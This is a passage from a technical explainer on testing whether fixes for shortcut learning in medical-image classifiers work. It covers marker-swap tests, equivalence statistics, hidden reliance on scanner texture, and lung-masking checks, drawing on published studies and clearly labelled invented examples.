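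Retraining can change the marker effect even without a correction. In the invented example of five training runs, the effect ranged from 0.1 to 2.2. A developer who retrained the network at 2.2 with an attention penalty and got 0.4 might have got the same result without the penalty. A fair comparison therefore includes a copy of the original network that receives the same further training on the same images without the correction. Pahde and colleagues made this comparison in their study of several fixes.

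Several runs are still necessary, preferably in pairs that share their starting settings. Suppose the five original networks have effects of 0.1, 1.9, 0.4, 2.2 and 0.9, and their corrected partners have effects of 0.0, 0.2, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1. The mean falls from 1.1 to 0.26, so the method seems to help. But the fourth corrected network still has an effect of 0.9, and the lower mean doesn't help a hospital that installs it.

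A fix can also shrink the marker effect by making every prediction less confident. Suppose a fix halves every log odds. A marker effect of 2 becomes 1, but every prediction stays on the same side of a 0.5 probability threshold, and the order of the images doesn't change. To catch this, the tester can divide the marker effect by the difference in mean log odds between images with and without the disease. If that difference falls from 4 to 2, the ratio is 0.5 both before and after the fix, so the network relies on the marker as much as before.

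### Why diagnostic accuracy belongs beside the marker test

A network that gives every patient a probability of 0.3 would pass any marker test but be useless. A tester should therefore report how well both networks diagnose the disease on unedited images as well as on the aligned and conflicting sets.

Masking can make a classifier worse. In *MedSAM-based lung masking for multi-label chest X-ray classification* (2025), researchers hid everything outside the lungs in the NIH images. Tight masks consistently lowered the classifiers' performance, probably because they removed useful context along with the distractions. Looser masks did less harm and made the classifiers better at recognising X-rays with no abnormal finding. The same patient could appear in both the training and test images, so the comparison between masks is more reliable than the scores.

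A lower score after a fix may only mean that a shortcut had inflated the original score. *Attri-Net* reports an AUROC of 0.873 on CheXpert for its ordinary network and 0.848 for a version trained to rely mainly on areas where the diseases usually appear. The paper suggests that the ordinary network may have scored higher by using irrelevant features. One way to check is to use a test set in which the suspected marker is equally common among patients with and without the disease. If the score falls there too, losing that marker as a shortcut cannot explain the fall.

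### What happened when researchers tested again

Pahde and colleagues provide the most detailed before-and-after results. They trained networks on 28,878 CheXpert images to recognise an enlarged heart, and brightened 10 per cent of the training images that showed one. Brightness can differ between scanners, so it can act as a site cue even though it is not a marker. They then tested each network on unaltered images and on a version of the test set in which they had brightened images of both classes.

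Both corrections in the table below first find a direction in the network's internal activity that represents the brightness. The penalty trains the network not to change its output when its activity moves in that direction. The editing method removes activity in that direction whenever the network runs, and needs no training. VGG16 and ResNet50 are convolutional networks.

| Network | Correction | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, brightened | Internal sensitivity |
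|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | None | 0.83 | 0.53 | 0.31 |
| VGG16 | Penalty | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.03 |
| VGG16 | Editing | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.13 |
| ResNet50 | None | 0.81 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| ResNet50 | Penalty | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.00 |
| ResNet50 | Editing | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.30 |
| Vision transformer | None | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| Vision transformer | Penalty | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.00 |
| Vision transformer | Editing | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.16 |

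(The last column measures how much the output depends on the brightness direction, with 0 meaning no dependence. The scale for the vision transformer differs from that for the other two.)

The penalty made the two convolutional networks almost as accurate on brightened images as on unaltered ones, without reducing their accuracy on the unaltered images.

A smaller gap between accuracy on unaltered and brightened images is not enough to confirm that a fix worked. Editing ResNet50 shrank the gap from 0.37 to −0.04, but it also lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 0.81 to 0.72, which is roughly 260 more mistakes on a test set of about 2,900 images. Removing the brightness direction also removes useful information that overlaps with it, and Pahde and colleagues call the resulting loss "collateral damage". A selective version, which edits the network's activity only when it detects the artefact,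 kept accuracy on unaltered images at 0.81 and reached 0.76 on brightened ones.

After the penalty, the vision transformer's internal sensitivity was 0.00, but its accuracy on brightened images had risen only from 0.25 to 0.31. A developer who checked only the sensitivity would have concluded that the fix had worked. Before the penalty, brightening made the network classify 97 per cent of normal hearts as enlarged, and an accuracy of 0.31 suggests that it still did so for most of them.

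The mathematics helps explain how this can happen. Let g be the gradient of the output with respect to the network's internal activity, meaning how fast the output changes as each part of that activity changes, and let h be the brightness direction. The penalty and the sensitivity score for the vision transformer are

penalty = (g · h)²

sensitivity = g · h

Training with the penalty pushes the sensitivity score towards zero, so a score of zero confirms only that the training worked as designed. The gradient describes very small changes in one direction, but brightening an image may change the activity by a large amount or in other directions as well. Conversely, ResNet50's accuracy on brightened images rose from 0.44 to 0.76 after editing, although its internal sensitivity hardly changed.

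In their experiment most like a printed marker test, Pahde and colleagues used pictures from inside the digestive tract. They added a timestamp to 10 per cent of the training pictures that showed disease. With the penalty, ResNet50's accuracy on test pictures with the timestamp rose from 0.62 to 0.96, while its accuracy on clean pictures stayed at 0.97. The vision transformer's accuracy on timestamped pictures stayed at 0.42, even though its internal sensitivity again fell to 0.00.

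These results include no measure of how much they would vary between training runs. The brightness and timestamp were also artificial. Pacemakers are a possible natural shortcut in CheXpert because they are more common in patients with enlarged hearts. The researchers found signs that their network used them, but did not report retesting for pacemakers after a correction.

### Checks that relied on heatmaps

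In *Attri-Net*, researchers added the tag "CXR-ROOM1" to half of the training chest X-rays that showed an enlarged heart. In the average of the maps that Attri-Net uses to predict an enlarged heart, 74.7 per cent of the tag's pixels were among the most important tenth of all pixels. When the researchers then trained the network with a penalty for placing evidence outside the central part of the image, the figure dropped to 0.2 per cent.

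This is stronger evidence than an ordinary heatmap would give, because the prediction depends only on the map. But the check largely repeats the penalty, which applied to evidence placed where the researchers knew the tag was. The network that draws the map still receives the whole image, so it could in principle detect the tag in the corner and make the heart look more abnormal on the map. Pasting the tag onto new images and comparing the predictions with and without it would show whether this happens.

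In *Localized Shortcut Removal*, Müller, Jacobs and colleagues (2022) put a second network, called a lens, in front of the classifier. The lens learns to make small changes to the image that hurt the classifier's performance. It is penalized for changing more than a small area, so it tends to remove compact features that predict the label very well. Many markers fit this description. The developer doesn't have to know in advance what the shortcut is.

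The researchers tested the lens on everyday pictures with planted shortcuts, training each network three times. When a coloured dot revealed the class, the lens raised accuracy on pictures without dots from 28.5 to 70.5 per cent, compared with 75.1 per cent for networks that had never seen the dots. It helped less with a text watermark across the whole picture, where accuracy in a choice between geese and pelicans rose from 52.4 to 61.0 per cent. With a small logo, accuracy rose from 51.9 to 74.1 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval was 9 points either way.

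Müller and colleagues also used the lens on COVID-QU-Ex, a collection of chest X-rays labelled healthy, COVID-19 or pneumonia. Without the lens, heatmaps were brightest in the corners, mostly over text. The heatmaps were brighter over the lungs when the lens was used, and it had visibly removed letters and other marks. The researchers used heatmaps because they had no X-rays known to be free of shortcuts. A swap test would not have needed such X-rays, because they could have exchanged the letters on a COVID-19 image and a healthy one, then compared how much the predictions changed with and without the lens.

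### Few tests have used real text

Further training on clean images barely reduced the ordinary network's reliance on the five planted symbols, so such training is evidently not enough to stop a network from using a marker. But those symbols, like the brightness and the tag, were artificial.

*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* used real text, but its networks identified the X-ray view, not a disease. A network trained on the original X-rays became significantly less accurate when the researchers removed the text. Networks trained on X-rays without text did well, whether the text had been painted over to match the background or covered with boxes. This is good evidence that removing text before training can prevent reliance on it. However, the view is an unusually easy case because the text often states it.

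Other studies with real markers address this question less directly. Health Imaging describes research by Paul Yi and colleagues on 40,561 radiographs of the arm and hand, which compared networks trained on the original images with networks trained after the technologists' initials were covered. *From Redaction to Restoration* (2026) removed printed text from medical images, filled the gaps in several ways, and checked whether a classifier could still tell types of scan apart, such as a chest X-ray from an abdominal CT. The scores were at least 0.998 out of 1 for every method, but the task is so easy that it probably wouldn't show whether the edits made diagnosis less accurate, and it does not measure reliance on the text.

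There seem to be few published tests that change real text on chest X-rays both before and after a disease classifier is corrected. The results with planted markers show that some fixes can work, but they don't show how often those fixes work on a hospital's own tokens.

### Two ways to pass without solving the problem

If a developer randomises markers in the training images using copies of a single letter L cut from one radiograph, the network may learn to ignore only that L. The fix will then appear to work when tested with the same L. In an invented example, the marker effect might fall from 1.8 to 0.03 for the L used in training, but only to 1.2 for another L from the same hospital with slightly thicker strokes. The experiments with brightness and timestamps by Pahde and colleagues have a similar limitation, because the second tests used the same artificial change that the corrections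 targeted.

A pass can tell the tester even less when the fix is masking. If the hospital's software blanks out the corners of every X-ray before the network receives it, a token pasted into a corner is erased. The network then receives identical images with and without the token, so the marker effect is exactly zero for every image. That result is true of the whole system for tokens in that corner, but it gives no information about the network, which may respond as strongly as ever to a token just outside the blank area.

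Many masking programs look for markers and cover only what they find, so the result also depends on how often they miss one. Suppose a program misses 5 per cent of tokens, and each missed token raises the log odds by 2. The mean effect is only 0.05 × 2 = 0.1, but for one patient in 20 the predicted odds of disease are more than seven times too high.

The tester can deal with this by running the test twice, once on the complete system and once with the masking switched off. The second result shows what would happen to a patient whose marker the software missed. Counting how many pasted markers the software finds, especially unfamiliar ones, is also useful.

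A black box used to mask a token can become a marker, which is why *Determining the anatomical site in knee radiographs using deep learning* avoided black boxes. If one hospital's tokens are larger than another's, the classifier could identify the hospital from the size of the box. A tester can check for this by swapping the boxes while keeping the anatomy the same.

### Testing with markers the fix did not use

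Setting some markers aside before the correction begins avoids testing the model on the same L that was used to fix it. The developer uses one group of markers for the fix, and the tester uses the other. The tester's group can simply contain different images of the same letter, but markers in different styles and positions make a harder and more useful test.

The test should use markers that were not used to make the fix, but some of them should have appeared in the original network's training data. A network trained at hospitals A and B may have learned their tokens as shortcuts, but it could not have learned hospital C's token. If the tester uses only C's token, it may have little effect on either the original or the corrected network, and the comparison won't show whether the fix worked.

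In an invented example of how to avoid this, a developer trains a network on images from six hospitals, each with its own token. The developer then randomises the tokens of four and leaves the other two unchanged.

| Tokens in the test | Effect before the fix | Effect after the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Four hospitals in the fix, same copies | 1.8 | 0.05 |
| Four hospitals in the fix, new copies | 1.7 | 0.2 |
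| Two hospitals left out of the fix | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| A seventh hospital, new to the network | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The first row suggests that the fix worked almost completely. The third row shows that the network has mostly learned to ignore four particular designs and still relies on the other two. The last row adds little, because the original network hardly responded to that token. After the test, the developer can include all six tokens in the final fix, but will then need new markers to test it.

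Moving a token to a different corner tests whether the fix depends on the token's position. A fix that works only in the usual corner could fail if a hospital starts placing the token elsewhere.

Images from a hospital not used in training are still useful, because they show whether the corrected network can diagnose patients there. Yang et al. (2023), in *On Mitigating Shortcut Learning for Fair Chest X-Ray Classification Under Distribution Shift*, tried five methods of reducing reliance on demographic information such as age or sex, and tested the networks at five outside hospitals. The methods could narrow the performance gaps between groups on the original data, but the improvement often did not carry over to the other hospitals. Markers may behave differently from demographic features, but a fix that works at the original hospital cannot be assumed to work elsewhere. The corrected network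 may also have started relying on another site cue, which a marker test would not reveal.

Markers are useful for testing a fix only if they weren't used to develop it. If the developer keeps adjusting the penalty and retesting until the network passes, the new markers have been used to choose the fix, and the final test needs a different set.

### Why "no significant shift" is not proof

If a developer reports that the marker effect remaining after a fix was "not statistically significant", the data may still be compatible with a large effect, especially if the test was small.

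An equivalence test is more useful because it checks whether the effect is small enough to ignore. The tester must first choose a margin, the largest acceptable effect. Suppose the margin is 0.2 log odds in either direction. An increase of that size multiplies the odds by about 1.22, which would raise a probability of 0.50 to 0.55, or 0.10 to 0.12. Whether that is acceptable depends on what doctors do with the prediction, and the tester should decide before seeing the results.

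The usual method consists of two one-sided tests, one to show that the effect is below +0.2 and another to show that it is above −0.2. With a 5 per cent error rate for each, the classifier passes if the whole 90 per cent confidence interval lies within the margin. For a reasonably large sample, the interval is

mean ± 1.645 × standard error

where the standard error describes how much the mean would typically vary if the tester repeated the experiment with new patients. Here are two invented tests of a corrected network, both with a mean effect of 0.05:

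| | Larger test | Smaller test |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| 90 per cent interval | −0.05 to 0.15 | −0.20 to 0.30 |
| p-value for "no effect" | 0.40 | 0.74 |
| Within the margin of 0.2? | Yes | No |

Neither test shows a significant effect. The smaller one fails the equivalence test because its results cannot rule out an effect of 0.30, so its higher p-value is not better evidence that the fix worked.

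If the marker effect varies between patients with a standard deviation of 1.2 log odds, the larger test needs (1.2/0.06)² = 400 patients, while the smaller one has only 64. This calculation assumes one image per patient and many different donor markers.

A fix can also pass when the remaining effect is statistically significant. With a mean of 0.10 and a standard error of 0.02, the 90 per cent interval is 0.07 to 0.13. The network almost certainly still responds to the marker, but by less than the margin.

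Results from the 400 patients can support a claim about one finished network, but not about the correction method in general. The five corrected networks in the earlier example had a mean effect of 0.26, with a 90 per cent interval from about −0.09 to 0.61, so the method would fail the test no matter how many patients the developer used for each network.

Even a convincing pass applies only to the mean effect, which can be zero when opposite effects cancel out. The tester should therefore run separate equivalence tests for groups that might respond differently, such as portable and non-portable images.

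### What zero flips can rule out

A tester may prefer to count changed decisions. Suppose pasting a marker into one image from each of 300 patients changes none of the predicted classes. The observed flip rate is 0, but the true rate could be higher, because a rare event can easily be absent from a small sample.

If the true flip rate is r, the chance of seeing no flips in n independent patients is (1 − r)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still give at least a 5 per cent chance of seeing none comes from solving

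(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05

For small r, the answer is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This shortcut is called the rule of three. For 300 patients it gives 3/300, so the tester can be 95 per cent confident that the flip rate is below about 1 per cent. At a hospital that takes 50,000 chest X-rays a year from similar patients, a 1 per cent flip rate would mean 500 changed decisions if every image received the marker. Lowering the upper limit to 0.1 per cent would require about 3,000 patients with no flips.

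If the 300 images come from only 100 patients, the upper limit may be closer to 3 per cent. And if they all carry the same L marker, the limit applies only to that marker.

The same reasoning applies to hospitals. Suppose a corrected classifier passes at all five hospitals where the developer tests it. The rule of three is too rough for such a small number, but the exact equation gives r = 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or 0.45. Even if the five hospitals were a random sample, the classifier could still fail at up to 45 per cent of the others.

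## What reliance can the test not detect?

A classifier can pass a marker test at every hospital where the developer tries it and still use the hospital to predict the disease. The tester changes one visible object, so the test can detect reliance only if changing that object affects the prediction. It can miss five kinds of reliance.

| Blind spot | Example | Why a marker test can miss it |
|---|---|---|
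| Untested cue | A chest drain | Nobody edits it |
| Diffuse cue | Scanner noise, contrast or framing | It has no outline to cut along |
| Redundant cues | A token and a black border that both indicate the hospital | After the token is gone, the border keeps the prediction the same |
| Cues that act only in combination | A token that counts only alongside its own hospital's scanner noise | Pasting the token onto another hospital's image has no effect |
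| Effect in a rare subgroup | A token that matters only in patients under 40 | The average over all patients is close to zero |

### Cues nobody thought to test

The test can't detect reliance on a cue that the tester doesn't suspect, because the tester has to choose what to edit. Adebayo and colleagues could test for the blur in their hand X-rays because they had planted it, but a hospital has no list of the cues its classifier might have learned.

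Even a large, repeated mark can go unnoticed for years. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) found one in ImageNet, a widely used collection of everyday photographs. Many of its training pictures of cartons have a line of Chinese text across the middle, naming a carton factory or someone who works there. No carton picture in the validation set has this text. A standard network, ResNet-50, recognised only 48 per cent of the validation cartons, compared with 76 per cent of pictures across all 1,000 classes.

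The researchers then laid a similar watermark over every validation image. ResNet-50's accuracy on cartons rose by 40 percentage points, while its overall accuracy fell from 76.1 to 49.4 per cent. The average probability it gave to "carton" rose by only 7.6 points, so much of the overall loss probably came from the text disturbing the network. But disturbance alone would not explain the higher accuracy on cartons. The insertion test worked well here, but only after somebody had noticed the watermark.

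People cannot see some of the cues a classifier might use. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) cites research in which networks predicted patients' race from several kinds of medical image, although human experts could not see the cues that revealed it. If race were linked to the diagnosis in the training data, a classifier could use it, and a tester would have no object to swap.

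### Three classifiers that use the hospital differently

An invented example shows how redundant cues and combinations affect the test. Suppose pneumonia is much more common at hospital A than at hospital B. Let m be 1 if an image has A's token and 0 if it doesn't, and let s be 1 if the image has the fine texture of A's scanner and 0 if it doesn't. To keep things simple, the classifiers below ignore the lungs. Their scores, in log odds, are:

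- Either-cue classifier: z = −3 + 6·max(m, s), where max(m, s) is 1 if the image has at least one of the cues
- Both-cues classifier: z = −3 + 6·m·s, where m·s is 1 only if the image has both
- Texture-only classifier: z = −3 + 6·s

An ordinary image from A has both cues, and all three classifiers give it a score of 3, or a probability of 0.95. An ordinary image from B has neither, and all three give it −3, or 0.05. An ordinary test set therefore cannot distinguish them, but editing the token can:

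| Classifier | Removing the token from an image from A | Inserting A's token into an image from B |
|---|---|---|
| Either-cue | 3 to 3 (no change) | −3 to 3 (+6) |
| Both-cues | 3 to −3 (−6) | −3 to −3 (no change) |
| Texture-only | 3 to 3 (no change) | −3 to −3 (no change) |

A tester who only removed tokens would wrongly conclude that the either-cue classifier ignores them, and one who only inserted tokens would wrongly conclude the same about the both-cues classifier.

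A two-way swap detects both, because one image loses A's token and the other gains it. However, only one of the two predictions changes. A tester who expects both scores to change, as they would if the classifier added up the cues, might dismiss this result as an accident.

No marker test can detect the texture-only classifier's reliance on the hospital. Its predictions depend entirely on the hospital, but it ignores the token, so its marker effect is exactly zero for every image. The test measures that effect correctly, and more patients, more donor markers or a stricter equivalence test would only make the tester more confident that it is zero.

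The test result also depends on which image receives the token. Suppose staff at A forgot to put the token on some images, so m is 0 and s is 1. Inserting the token into one of these has no effect on the either-cue classifier but raises the both-cues classifier's score by 6. The reverse happens with images from B, so testing both kinds of image can show how a classifier combines the token with the rest of the image.

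When a classifier uses more than two cues, even a two-way swap can fail to detect its reliance on the token. Suppose A's images also have a distinctive border, and a classifier predicts pneumonia whenever at least two of the three cues (token, texture and border) match A. After a swap, the image from A still has two of its cues and the image from B has gained only one, so neither prediction changes, even though the token decides the prediction whenever the texture and border disagree. Real networks rarely follow such an all-or-nothing rule, so a swap might still move the score a little, and log odds could show this when the flip rate does not.

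### When one cue covers for another

Li and colleagues measured something like this with composite pictures of cars. The network had to distinguish "urban" cars, such as sedans, from "country" ones, such as trucks. Each picture also had an urban or country background and an urban or country object beside the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. In the training pictures, the background and the object each matched the type of car 95 per cent of the time.

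A standard network was 97.6 per cent accurate on pictures with the same pattern as its training pictures. Its accuracy fell by 15.3 percentage points when only the background broke the pattern and by 11.2 points when only the object did. When both broke it, accuracy fell by 69.2 points, far more than the 26.5-point sum of the two separate losses. Changing one cue at a time would have greatly underestimated how much the network depended on the two together.

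This doesn't prove that the network worked like the either-cue classifier. It may have added the cues together, with either one usually enough to keep the score on the right side of the threshold. In that case, the change in log odds would have shown an effect that was mostly missing from accuracy. Log odds would not help with the either-cue classifier, because removing one cue leaves its score unchanged.

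### How much of an X-ray reveals its source?

The texture-only classifier matters because a network can recognise a hospital by more than its markers. Hospitals also differ in their scanners, exposure settings, image processing and patient positioning. *Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024) describes the result as a distinctive "style" and classes it separately from shortcuts such as chest tubes and rulers. A tester can cut out a marker letter, but changing the style means changing every pixel, including those in the lungs.

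Zech and colleagues measured how widely this information was spread over the image. They took 100 NIH radiographs and examined the evidence from each cell of the 7 by 7 grid separately. A token covers only a few cells, but on average 35.7 of the 49 cells were each enough to identify the hospital as NIH with at least 95 per cent certainty. The number ranged from 21 to 49 across the images.

However, the 49 cells come from the network's last convolutional layer, where each cell can depend on pixels well outside its own square of the X-ray, so a cell over the lung may partly reflect a nearby token. Cropping the markers out before training gives stronger evidence.

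Groups of scans can differ in several ways at once, and swapping text does not detect reliance on the other differences. One network separated Mount Sinai's ward scans from its emergency scans without error. The emergency scans had both distinctive text and inverted black and white, so a pneumonia classifier that used the inversion could still pass a test that swapped only the text.

In 2025, researchers in two studies trained networks to identify which of four public collections (NIH, CheXpert, MIMIC-CXR or PadChest) a chest X-ray came from. Guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. In *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, Dack and Dai (2025) took 100,000 images from each collection, converted them to the same size and file format, and kept each patient's images in either the training or the test set. They then removed different kinds of information and trained new networks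 on what was left. The table gives the results for ResNet-50 as F1 scores, where 100 is perfect. An F1 score combines the share of a collection's images that the network identified with the share of images it assigned to that collection that did come from it.

| What the network received | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Area around the lungs, top corners blacked out | 99.3 |
| Lungs, heart and nearby vessels only | 99.0 |
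| Area around the lungs, cut into patches and shuffled | 97.8 |
| Outlines of the organs and bones | 88.6 |
| Flat shapes of the organs and bones | 86.6 |
| Area around the lungs, all pixels shuffled | 62.5 |

The second row matters most for marker tests. Removing everything outside the lungs, heart and nearby vessels left almost no markers, but the network still identified the collection nearly every time. Shrinking the lung area to 32 by 32 pixels, far too small for a printed letter to be legible, lowered the score only to 93.7.

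Shuffling all the pixels destroys every shape and texture and leaves little more than the mix of grey shades. Those shades were enough for a score of 62.5, even though the researchers had given every image the same average brightness and spread of values. The much higher score for shuffled patches suggests that fine texture accounted for most of the rest of the original score.

Dack and Dai conclude that brightness and texture mattered most and that anatomical structure was "largely irrelevant". The claim about anatomy seems too strong, because a score of 87 from flat shapes is far above guessing. The lungs fill more of the image in PadChest, with the left lung taking up about 17 per cent, compared with 12 to 14 per cent in the other collections. Differences in framing, posture or build could explain this. Another network produced the shapes, and its mistakes may differ between collections,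 so the shapes may also contain some information about image style.

Varying the images during training did little to remove the cue. The supplement to *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging* lists 13 random changes tried, including added noise, shifts in brightness and contrast, smoothing, and sharpening. The score for the lung area fell only from 99.3 to 98.3. Such changes are therefore probably not a reliable way to stop a network from recognising an image's source.

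*Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan, 2025) used only PA images, so its network could not identify a collection by its mix of AP and PA views. The network's overall F1 score was 0.993 (on a scale from 0 to 1), and its lowest score for any collection was 0.921, for CheXpert. But these images still had their printed text. Dack and Dai removed nearly all the text but included every frontal view. Neither study controlled for both view and text, although it seems unlikely that view alone could explain a score of 99.

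Some of the differences these networks detected may come from how each collection was processed rather than from the hospitals. The teams that released the images shrank them and adjusted their contrast in different ways, and converting all the files to one format does not undo this. A hospital might therefore be harder to recognise when its images go straight from the scanner to a classifier. The distinction matters less for a classifier trained on several public collections, because it can learn any difference in its training data.

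### Identifying a hospital is not the same as using it

A source classifier shows that an image contains information about its source, but not that a disease classifier uses that information. A network trained to detect pneumonia benefits from telling hospitals apart only if the hospital helps to predict pneumonia. When Zech and colleagues made pneumonia equally common at both training hospitals, their networks did about as well on images from Indiana as on images from those hospitals, although the two hospitals were presumably as easy to tell apart as before.

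The two scanner makes in PadChest allow a similar comparison within one hospital. In the training images that Pedersen and colleagues used, 8.7 per cent of X-rays from one make and 9.3 per cent from the other showed an enlarged heart, so knowing the scanner would hardly help to predict one. Pneumothorax was much more common on the second make. The probes' confidence rose early for pneumothorax, which suggests a shortcut, but gave no clear sign of one for enlarged hearts. This would be expected if a network uses the scanner only when it is informative, although the pneumothorax result rests on very few cases from the first make.

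Rafferty and colleagues warn that disease classifiers may exploit the differences that their source classifier found. They also report that disease classifiers did much worse on collections they weren't trained on. For example, a DenseNet-161 trained on MIMIC-CXR had an average AUROC of 0.879 on new images from MIMIC-CXR but 0.501 on CheXpert, no better than guessing.

Each disease classifier was trained on a single collection, so all its training images had the same source, and the source could not have helped it predict the label. The first result therefore does not explain the second. The networks may have used shortcuts within the collection, such as the ward or the scanner. They may also have failed because the new images looked different or the collections defined their labels differently.

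If a classifier can identify the source of an X-ray almost perfectly, a disease classifier trained on several sources with different disease rates may be relying on the hospital, even if it passes a marker test. The source classifier's accuracy alone does not show whether the disease classifier does so.

### Correcting one shortcut can strengthen another

A fix that targets markers may not stop the network from using the hospital's other cues. Suppose a network starts with the score z = −3 + 3·m + 3·s, where m and s are again the token and the scanner texture. A developer penalises any response to the token, and the retrained network has the score z = −3 + 6·s. The network now passes the marker test because the marker effect has fallen from 3 to 0, but the effect of the texture has doubled. On ordinary images, where m = s, every prediction is the same as before.

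Li and colleagues found this pattern with their composite car pictures. They tried four correction methods that require labels for the cues in each training picture. When they supplied labels for only one of the two cues, the network's reliance on the other increased in all eight comparisons, by factors from 1.2 to 3.9.

The largest increase came from a method that resamples the training pictures so that the known cue no longer predicts the type of car:

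| Accuracy lost when the test picture has | No correction | Correction for the object |
|---|---|---|
| The wrong object | 11.0 points | None (a gain of 2.5) |
| The wrong background | 15.4 points | 60.2 points |
| Both wrong | 68.8 points | 62.4 points |

The network now depended on the background instead of the object, so the loss when both cues were wrong had hardly changed. A tester who changed only the object would still have reported a complete success.

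Correcting for both cues worked better. One of the four methods eliminated the combined loss, but its accuracy on pictures with the usual pattern fell from 97.6 to 89.0 per cent. The paper's own method, which trains a separate final layer for each kind of shortcut, had a combined loss of 5.9 points and kept accuracy on the usual pattern at 96.7 per cent. The developer still has to know which kinds of shortcut to correct.

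The experiment closest to a marker fix was more reassuring. The researchers randomly added the watermark to ImageNet training pictures of all classes, much as a developer might randomise hospital tokens. Adding the watermark to test pictures then lowered accuracy by 5.8 points, down from 25.4. The loss from changing the background rose only from 5.19 to 5.34 points, and reliance on texture barely changed. However, the researchers retrained only the network's last layer, which may have limited how far the network could shift to other cues.

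Some of the other increases on ImageNet are too small to mean much. For instance, the gain on cartons from adding the watermark rose from 30 to 36 points after training to reduce reliance on texture. ImageNet has 50 validation pictures per class, so the difference is three pictures.

There seems to be no equally clear demonstration in chest X-rays. The closest is *MIMM-X* (2025), which trained networks to detect pleural effusion from images in which the diagnosis was linked to sex, age and a third factor. The ordinary network was 85.4 per cent accurate when those links held and 57.4 per cent accurate when they were reversed. A network corrected for all three factors at once scored 81.7 and 70.2 per cent respectively. This shows that correcting several shortcuts together can help, but not whether correcting only one would have made the network rely more on the others.

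A classifier could still plausibly shift from relying on markers to relying on scanner texture. The car pictures had only two planted cues, whereas real X-rays from two hospitals may differ in dozens of ways. If the hospitals' disease rates also differ, every cue that remains after a marker fix still helps predict the label.

### Effects hidden by the average

A marker may affect only a small group of patients. In the PadChest images that Rafferty and colleagues used, 6.3 per cent of cases were under 40. Suppose a token raises the log odds by 2 only in those patients. The mean effect is 0.063 × 2, or about 0.13, which is inside a margin of 0.2. The classifier could pass an equivalence test even though the token multiplies the odds of disease by more than seven for patients under 40.

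Testing patients under 40 separately would reveal this, but it takes many more patients. A random sample of 400 would include about 25 patients under 40. If the effect within that group had a standard deviation of 1.2, the standard error would be 1.2/√25 = 0.24, and the 90 per cent confidence interval would extend about 0.39 either side of the mean. It can't fit inside a margin of 0.2, whatever the mean is. To include 400 patients under 40, the tester would have to draw a random sample of about 6,300 or deliberately select younger patients.

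An average score can hide poor performance on pneumothorax patients without chest drains, who may be the group that matters most. Pedersen and colleagues cite an earlier study of the NIH images in which a network's AUROC for pneumothorax was 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on those without. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) also found that excluding images with drains lowered performance in both the NIH collection and CheXpert. In the NIH test set that Pedersen and colleagues used, 63 per cent of the pneumothorax images showed a drain, so an average over those images mostly describes patients who had already been treated.

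The same imbalance could distort a marker test. If a visible drain is enough to determine the prediction, a hospital token may have an effect only on images without a drain. These are a minority of the positive images, but they show the untreated patients, who most urgently need a correct diagnosis.

A tester can check groups like these only if someone has recorded them. Age and sex are often recorded, but chest drains usually are not. Checking many groups also produces false alarms. With a 5 per cent false-positive rate, a tester who examined 40 groups in which the marker had no effect would expect two significant results.

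## Which other checks find what marker tests miss?

A marker test changes one suspected cue and leaves the lungs alone. A tester can also hide the lungs. If the classifier still detects lung disease, it must be using information from somewhere else, and the tester doesn't need to guess where beforehand.

### Hiding the lungs

Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Mask of truth* on 93,203 frontal radiographs from PadChest, with five findings including pleural effusion and pneumonia. They trained networks on full images, then tested them on images with parts hidden. In some images they hid either just the lungs, following their exact outline, or the whole rectangle around them, which also contains the heart. In others they showed only the lungs or only the rectangle.

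For pleural effusion, the AUROC was 0.86 with the lungs hidden and 0.47 with only the lungs visible. The networks may have been detecting the fluid itself, so these results don't prove that they ignored the lungs. The fluid collects at the lower edges of the lungs and looks white, so a program that outlines the lungs may leave it outside. Hiding the lungs would then leave the fluid in view, and showing only the lungs would remove it. The AUROC of 0.91 with only the rectangle visible fits this explanation. The networks had also never seen images with missing parts in training, which may have lowered the 0.47 further.

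Networks trained and tested with the whole rectangle hidden provide stronger evidence. They reached an AUROC of 0.74 for pneumonia and at least 0.85 for effusion, although the images showed little more than the neck, shoulders, upper abdomen and background. Differences between hospitals cannot explain these scores, because PadChest comes from a single hospital. The networks may have used the view, the scanner, a marker, or signs of the patient's age and build.

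The size of the hidden area is another possible cue. In a parallel experiment on retinal photographs, Sourget and colleagues trained networks on the optic disc alone. When they slightly enlarged the visible area in only one class of test images, the AUROC rose to 1.0.

The researchers also asked a radiology resident to read some of the X-rays. In images with the lungs or the rectangle hidden, the resident spotted two of 35 findings, and one of those was an enlarged heart that was still in view. The networks were probably using something a doctor would not recognise as disease, although this evidence comes from one reader and a small sample.

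Hiding the lungs leaves all the cues in the borders in place, whereas a marker test can miss a classifier's use of the marker if other cues provide the same information. The texture-only classifier from the earlier invented example passes every marker test, but it would score just as well with the lungs hidden, because the scanner's texture is also in the borders. The check does not reveal which cue the classifier used. If the network was trained on images with the lungs hidden, a high score shows only that the borders contain useful information, which a network given the whole image may not need.

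### Patients who break the pattern

A chest drain usually lies inside the rectangle that covers the lungs, so hiding the lungs hides the drain too. To test for reliance on drains without editing any images, a tester can instead compare the classifier's results for patients with the disease who have a drain and those who don't.

*Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* did this for pneumothorax. The researchers trained networks on CheXpert and built test sets of 300 images with pneumothorax and 300 without. None of the images without pneumothorax showed a drain. The table gives the AUROC for networks developed on 24,000 images.

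| Pneumothorax images in the test set | CheXpert | NIH |
|---|---|---|
| All with a drain | 0.847 | 0.811 |
| Half with a drain | 0.810 | 0.744 |
| None with a drain | 0.767 | 0.655 |

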